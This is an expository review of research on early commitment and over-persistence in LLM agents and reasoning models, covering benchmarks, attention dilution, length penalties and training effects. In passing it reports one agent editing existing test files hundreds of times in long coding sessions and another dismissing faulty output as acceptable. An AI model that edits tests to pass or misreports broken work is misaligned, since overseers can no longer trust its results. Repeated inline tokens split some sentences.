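The studies of early and late stopping differ partly in how they define late stopping. Zhang's agents were limited to 8 or 16 actions. In the deep-search tests, where early endings were common, GLM-4.7 averaged 27.7 tool calls with 100 turns available. An agent that continued past 16 useless results and gave up after the 28th would have stopped too late in Zhang's study but too early in the deep-search tests.

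The same run of bad results also means different things in the two settings. Let $b$ be the chance that a source is broken before the agent has tried it, and $u$ the chance that a search of a working source returns nothing useful. If a broken source never helps and the searches are independent, then after $k$ useless results

$$P(\text{broken}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,u^k}.$$

Suppose $b = 0.2$ and $k = 5$. In a small collection where half of all searches help ($u = 0.5$), the probability that the source is broken is 0.89, so the agent should leave. On a hard web question where nine out of ten searches find nothing ($u = 0.9$), the probability is only 0.30, so five failures are a poor reason to quit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why stopping after five useless results could help in Zhang's test and hurt on BrowseComp.

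The models differ too. Most of Zhang's were small, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 5, came closest to stopping based on the evidence. The deep-search agents were much larger than Zhang's open models. The link between these agents' struggle scores and inconclusive endings also hints that they are somewhat sensitive to accumulated failure.

A simpler possibility is that stopping too early and going on too long are both the same failure to base stopping on evidence. If so, the same model should make both mistakes, and several do. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 3 of the 122 questions on which it reached five useless judgments, which looks like going on too long. But with the broken tool it answered 156 of 300 questions overall, typically on its second action, and got 13 right. With a broken tool, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until the end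 on 45%. In *AssistantBench* (2024), an older test, web agents' accuracy was near zero in both very short and very long runs.

Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode provides a more direct comparison because the model and the task stayed the same. With a broken tool, the model answered 97% of questions, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result, up from 2%. Its average success still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%, but it was no better at matching when it stopped to the evidence.

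This would also explain why pushing an agent away from one error so often produces the opposite one. Zhang and colleagues got better results for Qwen2.5-7B by correcting both at once. Stating the limit discouraged it from answering on the second action, and the enforced rule ended its long runs. Together they raised its success rate to 37.5%, compared with 32.8% for the stated limit alone and 23.7% for the rule alone.

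Other systems put similar controls around the model. In *Harness-Search* (2026), an agent can only propose to finish. A separate component then tries to write an answer from the evidence collected, and sends the agent back to search if something is missing. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that tells the agent to stop after several searches in a row have added little, and to continue when recent searches have been useful but the model's confidence in the correct answer is still low. The second test requires knowing the correct answer, so it can guide training but can't be used when the agent is answering a user's question.

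## Is the cause the length of the context, its content or the number of steps?

As an episode goes on, an agent's context gets longer, its record of dead ends grows and the number of steps rises. The four views differ on which of these changes causes early commitment, but in an ordinary episode all three changes happen at once. The longest episodes also tend to involve the hardest questions, which can make length look harmful when it isn't.

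### Why long episodes fail more often

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90% right, and takes 40 steps on each of 100 hard questions and gets 20% right. Suppose also that it would get 20% of the hard questions right with a context of any size. The long episodes then have lower accuracy because of a selection problem, in which the hard questions take more steps and so end up in the long group, and not because of their length.

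The same thing can happen with early stopping. If the agent gives up on 5% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, giving up is ten times as common in long episodes, even if the accumulated text never affected the decision to stop.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But the result reversed when they compared different agents on the same bug. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, and averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Because this second comparison is between different agents, it may only show that better agents take more steps. Neither comparison shows how extra steps affect a given agent on a given bug.

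The same data provide little evidence that agents check less when the work is longer. Among six agents studied more closely, the strong ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps on tests and other validation whatever the size of the required fix, and the weak ones spent 12% to 19%. However, the size of a fix is only a rough guide to the length of a run.

The cleanest way to avoid the selection problem is to put the same problems in different contexts, as Rodionov's team did using Shakespeare's plays. Each problem is then compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison. The team's resampling test also kept the reasoning identical. Studies of ordinary episodes can only adjust for difficulty, as Xia's team did by grouping questions by how often a model solved them, and they can't remove the effect of any difficulty that their measure misses.

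Tasks that come with longer context may also be harder, and a baseline without that context can show how much harder. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) gave agents the record of an earlier task to help with a new one, and grouped the new tasks by the length of that record. Without any record, agents succeeded on 55.2% of the tasks in the group with the shortest records and 18.9% in the group with the longest, so the tasks paired with long records were harder to begin with.

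### The same operations in three versions

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the text, and concluded that the number of steps is what makes agents perform worse. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, none of them close to today's best. Six are open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three are commercial (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku).

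The model did four kinds of task. In three of them, it received a series of operations and reported the result. It updated several account balances, followed one variable through a series of assignments, or applied edits to a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time.

For the first three, Mittal presented the same operations in three versions. In the natural version, they arrive one per turn and the whole history stays in the context. In the compressed version, they also arrive one per turn, but the model sees only a window of the history and a state carried over from earlier turns. In the padded version, which contains no filler despite its name, they all arrive in a single turn.

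Mittal measured the decline in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The slope is the change in log-odds each time the number of steps doubles. For a model that starts at 80% success, or odds of 4 to 1, a slope of −0.44 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$. The new odds are about 2.6 to 1, which is a success rate of 72%. The same calculation for all three versions, over one doubling and over the four doublings from 2 to 32 steps, gives:

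| Version | Slope | After one doubling | After four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 72% | 41% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 67% | 20% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 73% | 45% |

The common start of 80% is only for illustration. In the study, the natural version had the highest success rate at every length.

Mittal argues that long contexts aren't the cause, because a shorter context made the decline steeper. Delivering everything in one turn didn't detectably change the slope, so the back-and-forth of many turns isn't the cause either. The remaining explanation is the number of dependent steps.

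This doesn't quite follow, because the compressed version also removes some of the model's own earlier work, and the model may have done worse because it lost something it needed. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their running-total task, where keeping only the most recent turns let a Gemma 3 model continue correctly for longer. That task needs only the latest total, so cutting older turns removed past mistakes without removing anything the model needed. Mittal also had no version that added text without adding operations, since the two increase together in both the natural and padded versions.

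More steps can lower success even if the model gets no worse at any of them. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. At 95% per step, a 16-step task succeeds 44% of the time. This formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so compounding explains only part of the decline.

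Mittal's projections to longer tasks deserve less weight. They are supposed to follow from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. That would give about 2% success at eight steps, but Mittal reports 42%. Averaging over models of very different reliability might explain the higher figure, though the paper doesn't describe it as such an average.

The study measures task success, not early stopping. In the three tasks behind the slopes, the model processes operations as they arrive, so it has no search to abandon. In the chain task, it could stop at the wrong link, and success fell sharply as the chain grew. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 100% with four links to 7% with sixteen. But the results don't distinguish a run that ended too soon from one that went in circles or broke down because the harness couldn't parse a reply. Parsing problems affected 21% of runs.

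### A fixed task in a growing environment

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, get closer to early stopping. They kept the instructions for 15 office-style tasks fixed and enlarged what the agent had to look through, such as a shop's product list or a set of course announcements. They measured the size of this environment as the number of tokens an agent would take in if it read everything it needed, from 8,000 to 256,000. With five versions of each task, every model had 75 attempts at each size. Accuracy in percent was:

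| Model | Context window | 8K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
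| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

For most models, the number of tool calls rose at first and then levelled off from about 96,000 tokens, even though the amount to read kept growing. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of limited exploration and note that models that retrieved more text tended to be more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash probably left a good deal unread at the 128,000-token size, since its runs averaged only about 101,000 tokens, though token counts differ somewhat between models.

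In one episode, an agent had to list every product that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and finished without adding anything to the list. This is a clear case of premature commitment, because one more call would have fetched the next page. Zeng and colleagues write that models often become "impatient" as context accumulates, but they give an example rather than a count.

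It's also unclear whether the accumulated text was responsible. A bigger shop takes more steps to search, so the text, the steps and the amount of work all grow even though the instructions don't change. The agent might still have stopped after 100 products if its context had been almost empty. Some models also filled their context windows, and the harness then dropped their oldest text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had context windows larger than the biggest environment and still fell to around 20%, so dropped text can't explain the whole decline.

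LOCA-bench also includes a small test of whether agents stop because they misjudge how much context they have left. At the 128,000-token size, the harness reported the remaining context after every tool call. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's dropped from 10.7% to 4.0%. GPT-5.2 gained less than three points, but its average run grew from 141,000 tokens to 617,000. A countdown of remaining context seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurry, so models evidently respond to this information differently.

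### Adding more work to the task

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened the tasks themselves. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying headphones online, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent wastes 50 actions on it. They inserted extra steps into tasks or joined several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs of agents using GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, at task lengths that varied widely between domains.

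Defining length this way keeps an agent's unnecessary steps from counting toward task length. But longer tasks are still harder, and they involve more steps and more text. Each level of the benchmark also includes all the tasks from the level below, plus longer ones. With the numbers from the opening example, accuracy would be 90% on a first level of easy questions and 55% on a second level that added the hard ones.

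The study provides little evidence about early commitment. A judge model sorted the failures into seven categories, such as planning errors, forgetting and false assumptions, but there was no category for stopping too early. The definitions of planning errors and false assumptions both mention premature stopping, so those totals presumably include some cases of it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramDistill*, provide a better test with current models. An agent gets a web application with missing features, along with a working copy that it can use but whose code it can't read. It has to restore between one and eight features, each building on earlier ones, and succeeds only if all of them work. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, attempted 300 of these tasks. The researchers then grouped the runs by the average size of the context at each step. Success rates in percent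 were:

| Average context | 1 feature | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6 | 51.8 | 24.2 |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0 | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5 | 33.3 | 23.1 |

Success was much lower with more features, even when contexts were similar in size. On the smaller tasks, success was also lower when contexts were longer, but the selection problem can explain that, because harder tasks produce longer contexts. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, those with longer contexts did slightly better (a correlation of +0.11). The comparison mixes models, and a stronger model may read more, but there's no sign here that length causes the decline.

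Compounding could account for much of the drop from one feature to eight. The nine models averaged 83.4% on single features, and $0.834^8$ is 23.4%, close to the 23.1% they averaged on eight. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 72% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 96% on single features but 32% on eight.

Kim and colleagues, unlike Mittal, also counted how often agents looked at the working copy and at their own version. With eight features instead of one, the average run was only about twice as long, at 251 steps instead of 124. For each feature, agents looked at the working copy 8.5 times instead of 34.6, and at their own version 6.8 times instead of 27.7. Some of this reduction is sensible, since one look at a page can reveal several features. But agents also left more of the required files untouched, 23.3% compared with 12.4%, which suggests that they cut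 their effort too far.

Three of the models also rebuilt whole applications from almost nothing. Kim and colleagues analysed 977 failures from these rebuilds, and 59.2% involved behaviour that the agent had never looked at in the working copy. They had instructed agents to keep exploring until they had covered everything they could discover, but in every run that an agent ended itself, it stopped before doing so. But they didn't compare effort at a fixed context size, so the drop in checking could come from the longer text, the larger task or both.

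### Adding text without adding steps

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, kept the number of steps the same and changed the text. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it did a small calculation and wrote down how many records it had seen so far. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, it got the count wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in the calculation stayed below 1%.

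Extra text can therefore do harm without extra steps, but the effect depends on its content. A shorter block of record codes the model had already seen made it miscount sooner than the longer irrelevant block did, although that difference is less certain. When Serval added no text but raised one of the model's own earlier counts by 10, the model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs. Like Sinha's models, this one had to reply at every step, so the experiment can show that a model loses track but not that it stops early.

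Filler that looks neutral can still affect a model through its form. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) reports that one block of bureaucratic prose, repeated until it filled a long context, changed a Claude Sonnet model's responses, while varied prose of the same kind had no measurable effect up to 150,000 tokens. This is a reason for caution about padding experiments in general, but less so for the Shakespeare results, because olympiad proofs shortened the model's reasoning about as much as the plays did. *AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that, at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was inside dense tool logs than when it wasn't.

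### The same task early and late in a session

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful design for studying commitment because it measured both effort and accuracy on identical tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro did each task both in a fresh session and in a long session of up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 coding tasks. In the long sessions, the conversation and the agent's own files carried over from task to task.

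In the long sessions, all three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens and took 26% to 51% fewer turns. On the assistant tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context could fill up, so running out of room is unlikely to be the cause. On the coding tasks, the models opened 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner.

All three models put in less effort, but that alone doesn't show that they committed too early. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of their usual accuracy on average, so most of what they skipped was probably unnecessary because they already knew the code from earlier tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. On the coding tasks, it wrote 60% fewer tokens, made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

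An agent can become less consistent even when its average score barely changes. GPT-5.4's average on the coding tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. A skipped check can also affect later tasks. In one assistant session, the agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across 1,574 runs in long sessions, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, and 86.7% with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The scripts weren't assigned at random, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

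Froger and colleagues also ran the same coding tasks, in the same order, with a window of one million tokens instead of 200,000, so that up to 900,000 tokens of old text stayed in place. Accuracy fell below the fresh-session level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, and effort fell further. This is fairly strong evidence that keeping more old text makes coding agents less thorough and less accurate. The evidence that the two effects are linked is weaker. In the 200,000-token sessions, DeepSeek's output recovered from 29% to 46% of its normal level just after the harness summarised the history, but its success rate did not recover.

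The longer history also contained more of everything, including useful facts about the code, old mistakes and details of unrelated bugs. To find out whether failures do more harm than other text, researchers would have to keep a session's length fixed and replace failed attempts with successful ones. Sinha's team ran a similar test with running totals, but no experiment on agents that can stop has done this.

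## Does the habit come from attention or from training?

Experiments that add text to a fixed problem show that context can shorten a model's checking, but they don't show how. One possible cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, which has to cover more tokens as the context grows. The other is training, which teaches a model when to stop, mostly on short, clean prompts. Better training data could change a learned habit, but a limit of attention might require a different architecture.

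### How attention thins out

Each time a model produces a token, its attention heads (components that each look up earlier text in their own way) give every token in the context a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score $s_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose that one of the $n$ tokens is relevant, that the other $n-1$ all have the same score, and that the relevant token's score is higher by $d$. Dividing top and bottom by $e$ to the power of the shared score gives

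$$w = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

With a lead of 8, $e^d$ is about 2,981. The relevant token then gets three quarters of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a context of 100,000, although its lead hasn't changed:

| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
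| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

This is attention dilution. Each tenfold increase in context adds about 2.3 to the lead the token needs, even when its competitors are unequal. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that a lead of $\ln\frac{n-1}{\delta}$ over the strongest competitor always secures a weight of at least $1-\delta$. For a weight of 0.75 at 100,000 tokens, that lead is 12.9. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a model with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores, so it can't raise the lead forever, and every head that attends to the whole context must eventually spread its weight thinly. The proof concerns sufficiently long inputs and doesn't show that today's contexts are long enough.

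The formula describes one head, but real models have many heads in many layers, and one head may compensate when another gives a token too little attention. Competing tokens also differ in score. If each filler token scores 3 points lower than the other competitors, it counts for about a twentieth as much, so 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare dilute attention only as much as 3,200 ordinary competitors would. Text that resembles the problem should therefore do more harm than text that clearly doesn't, but Olympiad proofs and Shakespeare's plays shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by similar amounts.

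Training also affects the size of the lead. *FocuSFT* (2026) used a 4,096-token agent record to compare two ways of fine-tuning a model. After standard fine-tuning, the model put 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context and most of the rest on the opening tokens, which tend to absorb spare attention. After fine-tuning designed to counter dilution, it put 41.4% on the content.

There is decent evidence that dilution makes models worse at finding things. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the cause of failed document retrieval at the million-token scale. One remedy, from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the context length and $s$ is a tuned constant. If the relevant token's score leads the others by $d$, that lead then contributes a factor of $n^{sd}$ instead of $e^d$,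 so the token keeps at least half the weight at any length as long as $sd$ is at least 1. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single correction of this kind can't suit every head, because heads need different amounts of scaling.

Failing to find something is different from stopping early, though. Dilution would explain early stopping only if it weakened a signal that normally prompts a check, such as an unproved step or a condition the model hasn't tested yet.

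### Lower accuracy with nothing extra to attend to

A direct test is to lengthen the input without giving the model anything more to attend to. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens in between.

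The researchers first used essays as filler and separately checked whether the models could still recite the problem word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short version. The model could evidently find the text but still failed to use it well.

Next, the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, $x_1$ is 100, $x_2$ equals $x_1$, and the model has to work out $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. Without padding, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces, it correctly wrote that $x_2$ is 100, but then wrote that the value of $x_2$ was missing and that the problem couldn't be solved.

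Finally, they masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the facts and the question. In the dilution formula, $n$ is then the same as in the short version, and nothing should change. Accuracy in percent was:

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
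| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these losses. The masked filler still puts distance between the facts and the question, and Du and colleagues attribute the decline to a position bias that models learn in training. Presumably the models had seen few examples in which a question came 30,000 tokens after the facts it depended on. The researchers also put the facts right next to the question, with the blank spaces in front of both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The spaces weren't masked in that test, so dilution may have contributed.

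The study measured accuracy, but not how long the models reasoned or whether they checked anything. Both open models are also old and small, and larger commercial models lost less accuracy when the input was padded with blank spaces. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task. The masking result shows that long inputs can reduce accuracy without dilution, but it doesn't show what makes a current reasoning model stop.

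### The effect of a very short addition

The effect of small additions is also hard to explain by dilution. In the experiment that held Qwen3-32B's reasoning fixed, adding 128 tokens increased the share of traces that ended by 5 percentage points, a fifth of the 25-point increase from adding 16,000 tokens.

Dilution predicts a much smaller share. The traces averaged about 2,400 tokens. Adding 128 tokens lowers the weight of a token with a lead of 8 from 0.55 to 0.54, while adding 16,000 instead lowers it to 0.14. The first 128 tokens therefore account for about 3% of the total drop, and no assumed lead raises that share above roughly 6%.

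This doesn't refute the attention explanation, because the decision to stop needn't change in proportion to attention, and some of the 5 points may be chance. But the explanation faces the same difficulty with Qwen3.5-27B, whose reasoning on easy mathematics problems shrank by 18% after a few hundred extra tokens. With a clean prompt, that model wrote about 8,000 tokens per problem. By the end, its own reasoning would have diluted its attention far more than the extra text could. The model seems more likely to be reacting to the presence of other material than losing track of the problem.

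### How a model learns when to stop

A reasoning model ends its trace by producing a special token, and it learns when to produce it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates finished traces, which teaches it how to reason and how long reasoning usually lasts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own traces and gets a reward for the result. Either method can give the model a length prior, a tendency to stop at a typical length.

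Such habits seem to be strong. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning matched problem difficulty somewhat on problems close to the training data. On other problems, length seemed mostly to reflect what the model had approximately memorised. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep writing out their reasoning after a user switches the reasoning mode off, especially on open-ended questions. If an explicit switch doesn't fully override the habit, it is less surprising that prompts asking for maximum effort left the Shakespeare effect almost unchanged.

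Training can also fail to teach a model to stop reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models, with about 4 billion parameters, that never finished reasoning on some prompts and would have filled the whole context window. Larger models from the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests, as an untested explanation, that the small models had not been trained with reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

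Rewards can favour brevity directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple form of length penalty, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer of $l$ tokens earns

$$R = 1 - \gamma l.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.00001 and, after 6,000 tokens, a model has a candidate answer that is right with probability 0.9. If it stops there, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846. If it checks for another 4,000 tokens, a right answer earns 0.90, so the check must raise the probability to 0.94 to give the same expected reward. A model trained this way learns to skip checks that add less than four points of accuracy, even when a user would want them.

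In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly with length penalties of different strengths. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of one set of competition problems when trained with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per problem, and 19.5% when trained without one, using more than 12,000.

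Short and long reasoning failed for different reasons. When a model wrote little, its repeated attempts at a problem hadn't settled on any one answer. Its most common answer was right more often when it wrote a lot, but individual attempts increasingly strayed from that answer, so cutting reasoning short sometimes helps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered most on questions a model solves only some of the time. Length made little difference on easy questions, and more reasoning barely helped on the hardest ones.

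A penalty can also leave useful checks in place. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that mainly penalises steps that don't bring the model closer to the right answer. The method shortened reasoning by 56.3% on average and raised accuracy by 4.3%.

Length penalties alone don't fully explain the Shakespeare effect. They count the tokens that a model writes, not the ones it reads, so they should shorten reasoning with or without the plays. They might explain the effect if extra text makes a problem seem easier to the model. Some penalties are stronger on problems that the model usually solves, which teaches it to be brief when a problem seems easy. Added text also raised Qwen3-32B's confidence in identical reasoning. Together these could produce the effect, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

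### Four versions of Olmo 3

If dilution were the whole cause, models with the same architecture should react to extra text in roughly the same way. Rodionov and colleagues were able to check this with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes versions from several stages of training. All four versions they tested have 7 billion parameters. One is an ordinary instruction-following model, and the other three are successive stages of the reasoning model. On MATH-500, the average numbers of tokens they wrote were:

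| Version | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After unrelated exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 925 | 1,162 (+26%) | 1,089 (+18%) |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 2,671 | 1,908 (−29%) | 1,611 (−40%) |
| Think, after preference training | 3,051 | 2,437 (−20%) | 2,395 (−22%) |
| Think, final | 3,664 | 2,859 (−22%) | 2,788 (−24%) |

The reasoning versions all wrote less when the prompt contained extra text, while the instruct version wrote more. Because all the versions share the same architecture, this is strong evidence that the habit comes from training. The largest reductions in length appear right after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning on the reasoning model, so the effect doesn't require a length penalty.

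The instruct version isn't a perfect control, because it writes only about a third as much to begin with, so it has less checking to cut. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-27B also wrote somewhat less after Shakespeare text, so the contrast may not hold for other model families.

Rodionov and colleagues then tried to train the effect away. They took the version from the supervised stage and trained it further on a tenth of its original data. A quarter of these examples, on average, stayed as they were. The rest had unrelated text in front, either Shakespeare or one or more earlier exchanges, up to 16,000 tokens. The tests used up to 32,000 tokens:

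| Added text | Cut in length, before | Cut in length, after | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens of exchanges | 33% | 7% | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 32,000 tokens of exchanges | 40% | 9% | 5.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 29% | 2% | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

The training nearly eliminated the reduction in length, even when the model was given twice as much text as it had practised on. We would expect this if the habit came from clean training examples, but training might also compensate for a weakness with another cause.

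With 32,000 tokens of exchanges, the model reasoned for almost as long as it did on the problem alone, but its accuracy still fell by 6.3 points, slightly more than before. If shorter reasoning had caused the whole loss, accuracy should have recovered with the length, so some of the harm must have another cause. Dilution or the position bias that Du and colleagues describe could account for it. The restored reasoning may also have looked like checking but included little of it, which is closer to what Rodionov and colleagues suggest.

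### Training agents on longer examples

Agents also learn from examples, and each example is a whole episode. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) asked how much of each episode a model should learn from. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B on 59,407 episodes in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had completed tasks at a computer's command line. For each version, they kept only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 response tokens of every episode.

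These figures, which the study shortens to 4K to 16K, measure training data. They aren't the size of the agent's context during the test or a limit on its steps. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks:

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
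| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Dang and colleagues describe agents that persist too little at 4K, productively at 12K, and too much at 16K. One task asked the agent to fix an old Fortran build, which has to fail before anyone can repair it. The 4K version succeeded in two of eight attempts and the 16K version in seven. On a web-scraping task, the 4K version never recovered after seeing the bug. Sometimes it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, which is a clear case of premature commitment.

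The 16K version had the opposite problem on the same task. It often wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to correct a minor formatting issue. It solved the task five times, compared with eight for the 8K version. Across all tasks, its successful runs averaged 12.7 steps, compared with 10.8 for the 12K version.

The evidence for early stopping at 4K and its repair is stronger than the evidence for over-persistence. Some of the extra steps at 16K come from a maze task that took about 21 steps and that none of the other three versions solved. The study's other example of over-persistence, a task in the text editor Vim, doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because the 16K version averaged 23 steps and the 4K version averaged 28. Differences of one or two successes in eight attempts could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their mathematical account of why the gains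 level off doesn't explain over-persistence.

Agents trained on shorter examples stop sooner, likely because cutting an episode off also removes its ending. Roughly 39,000 of the 59,407 episodes ran past 8,192 tokens, so the 8K version was trained without their endings. The only endings left in its training data came from short episodes, and those left at 4K came from even shorter ones, so neither version had any examples of a task ending late.

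The choice of training episodes matters as well as their length. The researchers trained the 8K version further on selected episodes of up to 16K tokens. When trained on the three quarters that were already most predictable to the model, it reached 126 successful attempts and still fixed the Fortran build seven times out of eight. When trained on the least predictable three quarters, it reached 114 and fixed the build once. An agent's persistence on a given task can evidently depend on a fairly small set of examples.

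Rewards can also push agents to persist. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents with a reward of $P/20$, where $P$ is the number of tests the agent's work passes. Each additional passed test adds 0.05 to the reward, and extra turns don't reduce it. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. This didn't happen in the main run with a 122-billion-parameter model, which used the same reward and no length penalty.

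In another of their runs, average turns rose from 22 to 30 because the agents were failing to summarise their history and repeated work they had forgotten. Extra turns can therefore come from either the reward or the context. A length penalty would have discouraged them in this run without restoring the lost memory.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers have found part of the habit of stopping in models' internal activations. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded these activations after models had read a mathematics problem but before they wrote any reasoning. A linear function of those activations predicted the length of the reasoning well, with a correlation of 0.84 for one model.

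The researchers then subtracted the average activations on easy problems from those on hard ones, which gave them a single direction in the model's activations. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models reason for longer, while pushing them the other way made the models reason less and generally do worse. The push works partly by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning, and it does not change the length of the final answer.

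This suggests a mechanism for the Shakespeare effect. If irrelevant text moves the activations towards the "easy" end of this direction, the model would stop sooner without being confused about the problem, which matches what Rodionov and colleagues saw in the traces. It would also explain why the model is more likely to end the same nearly finished reasoning when the plays are in its context. But Sheng and colleagues worked with plain problems, so their study doesn't show how the direction responds to a crowded context.

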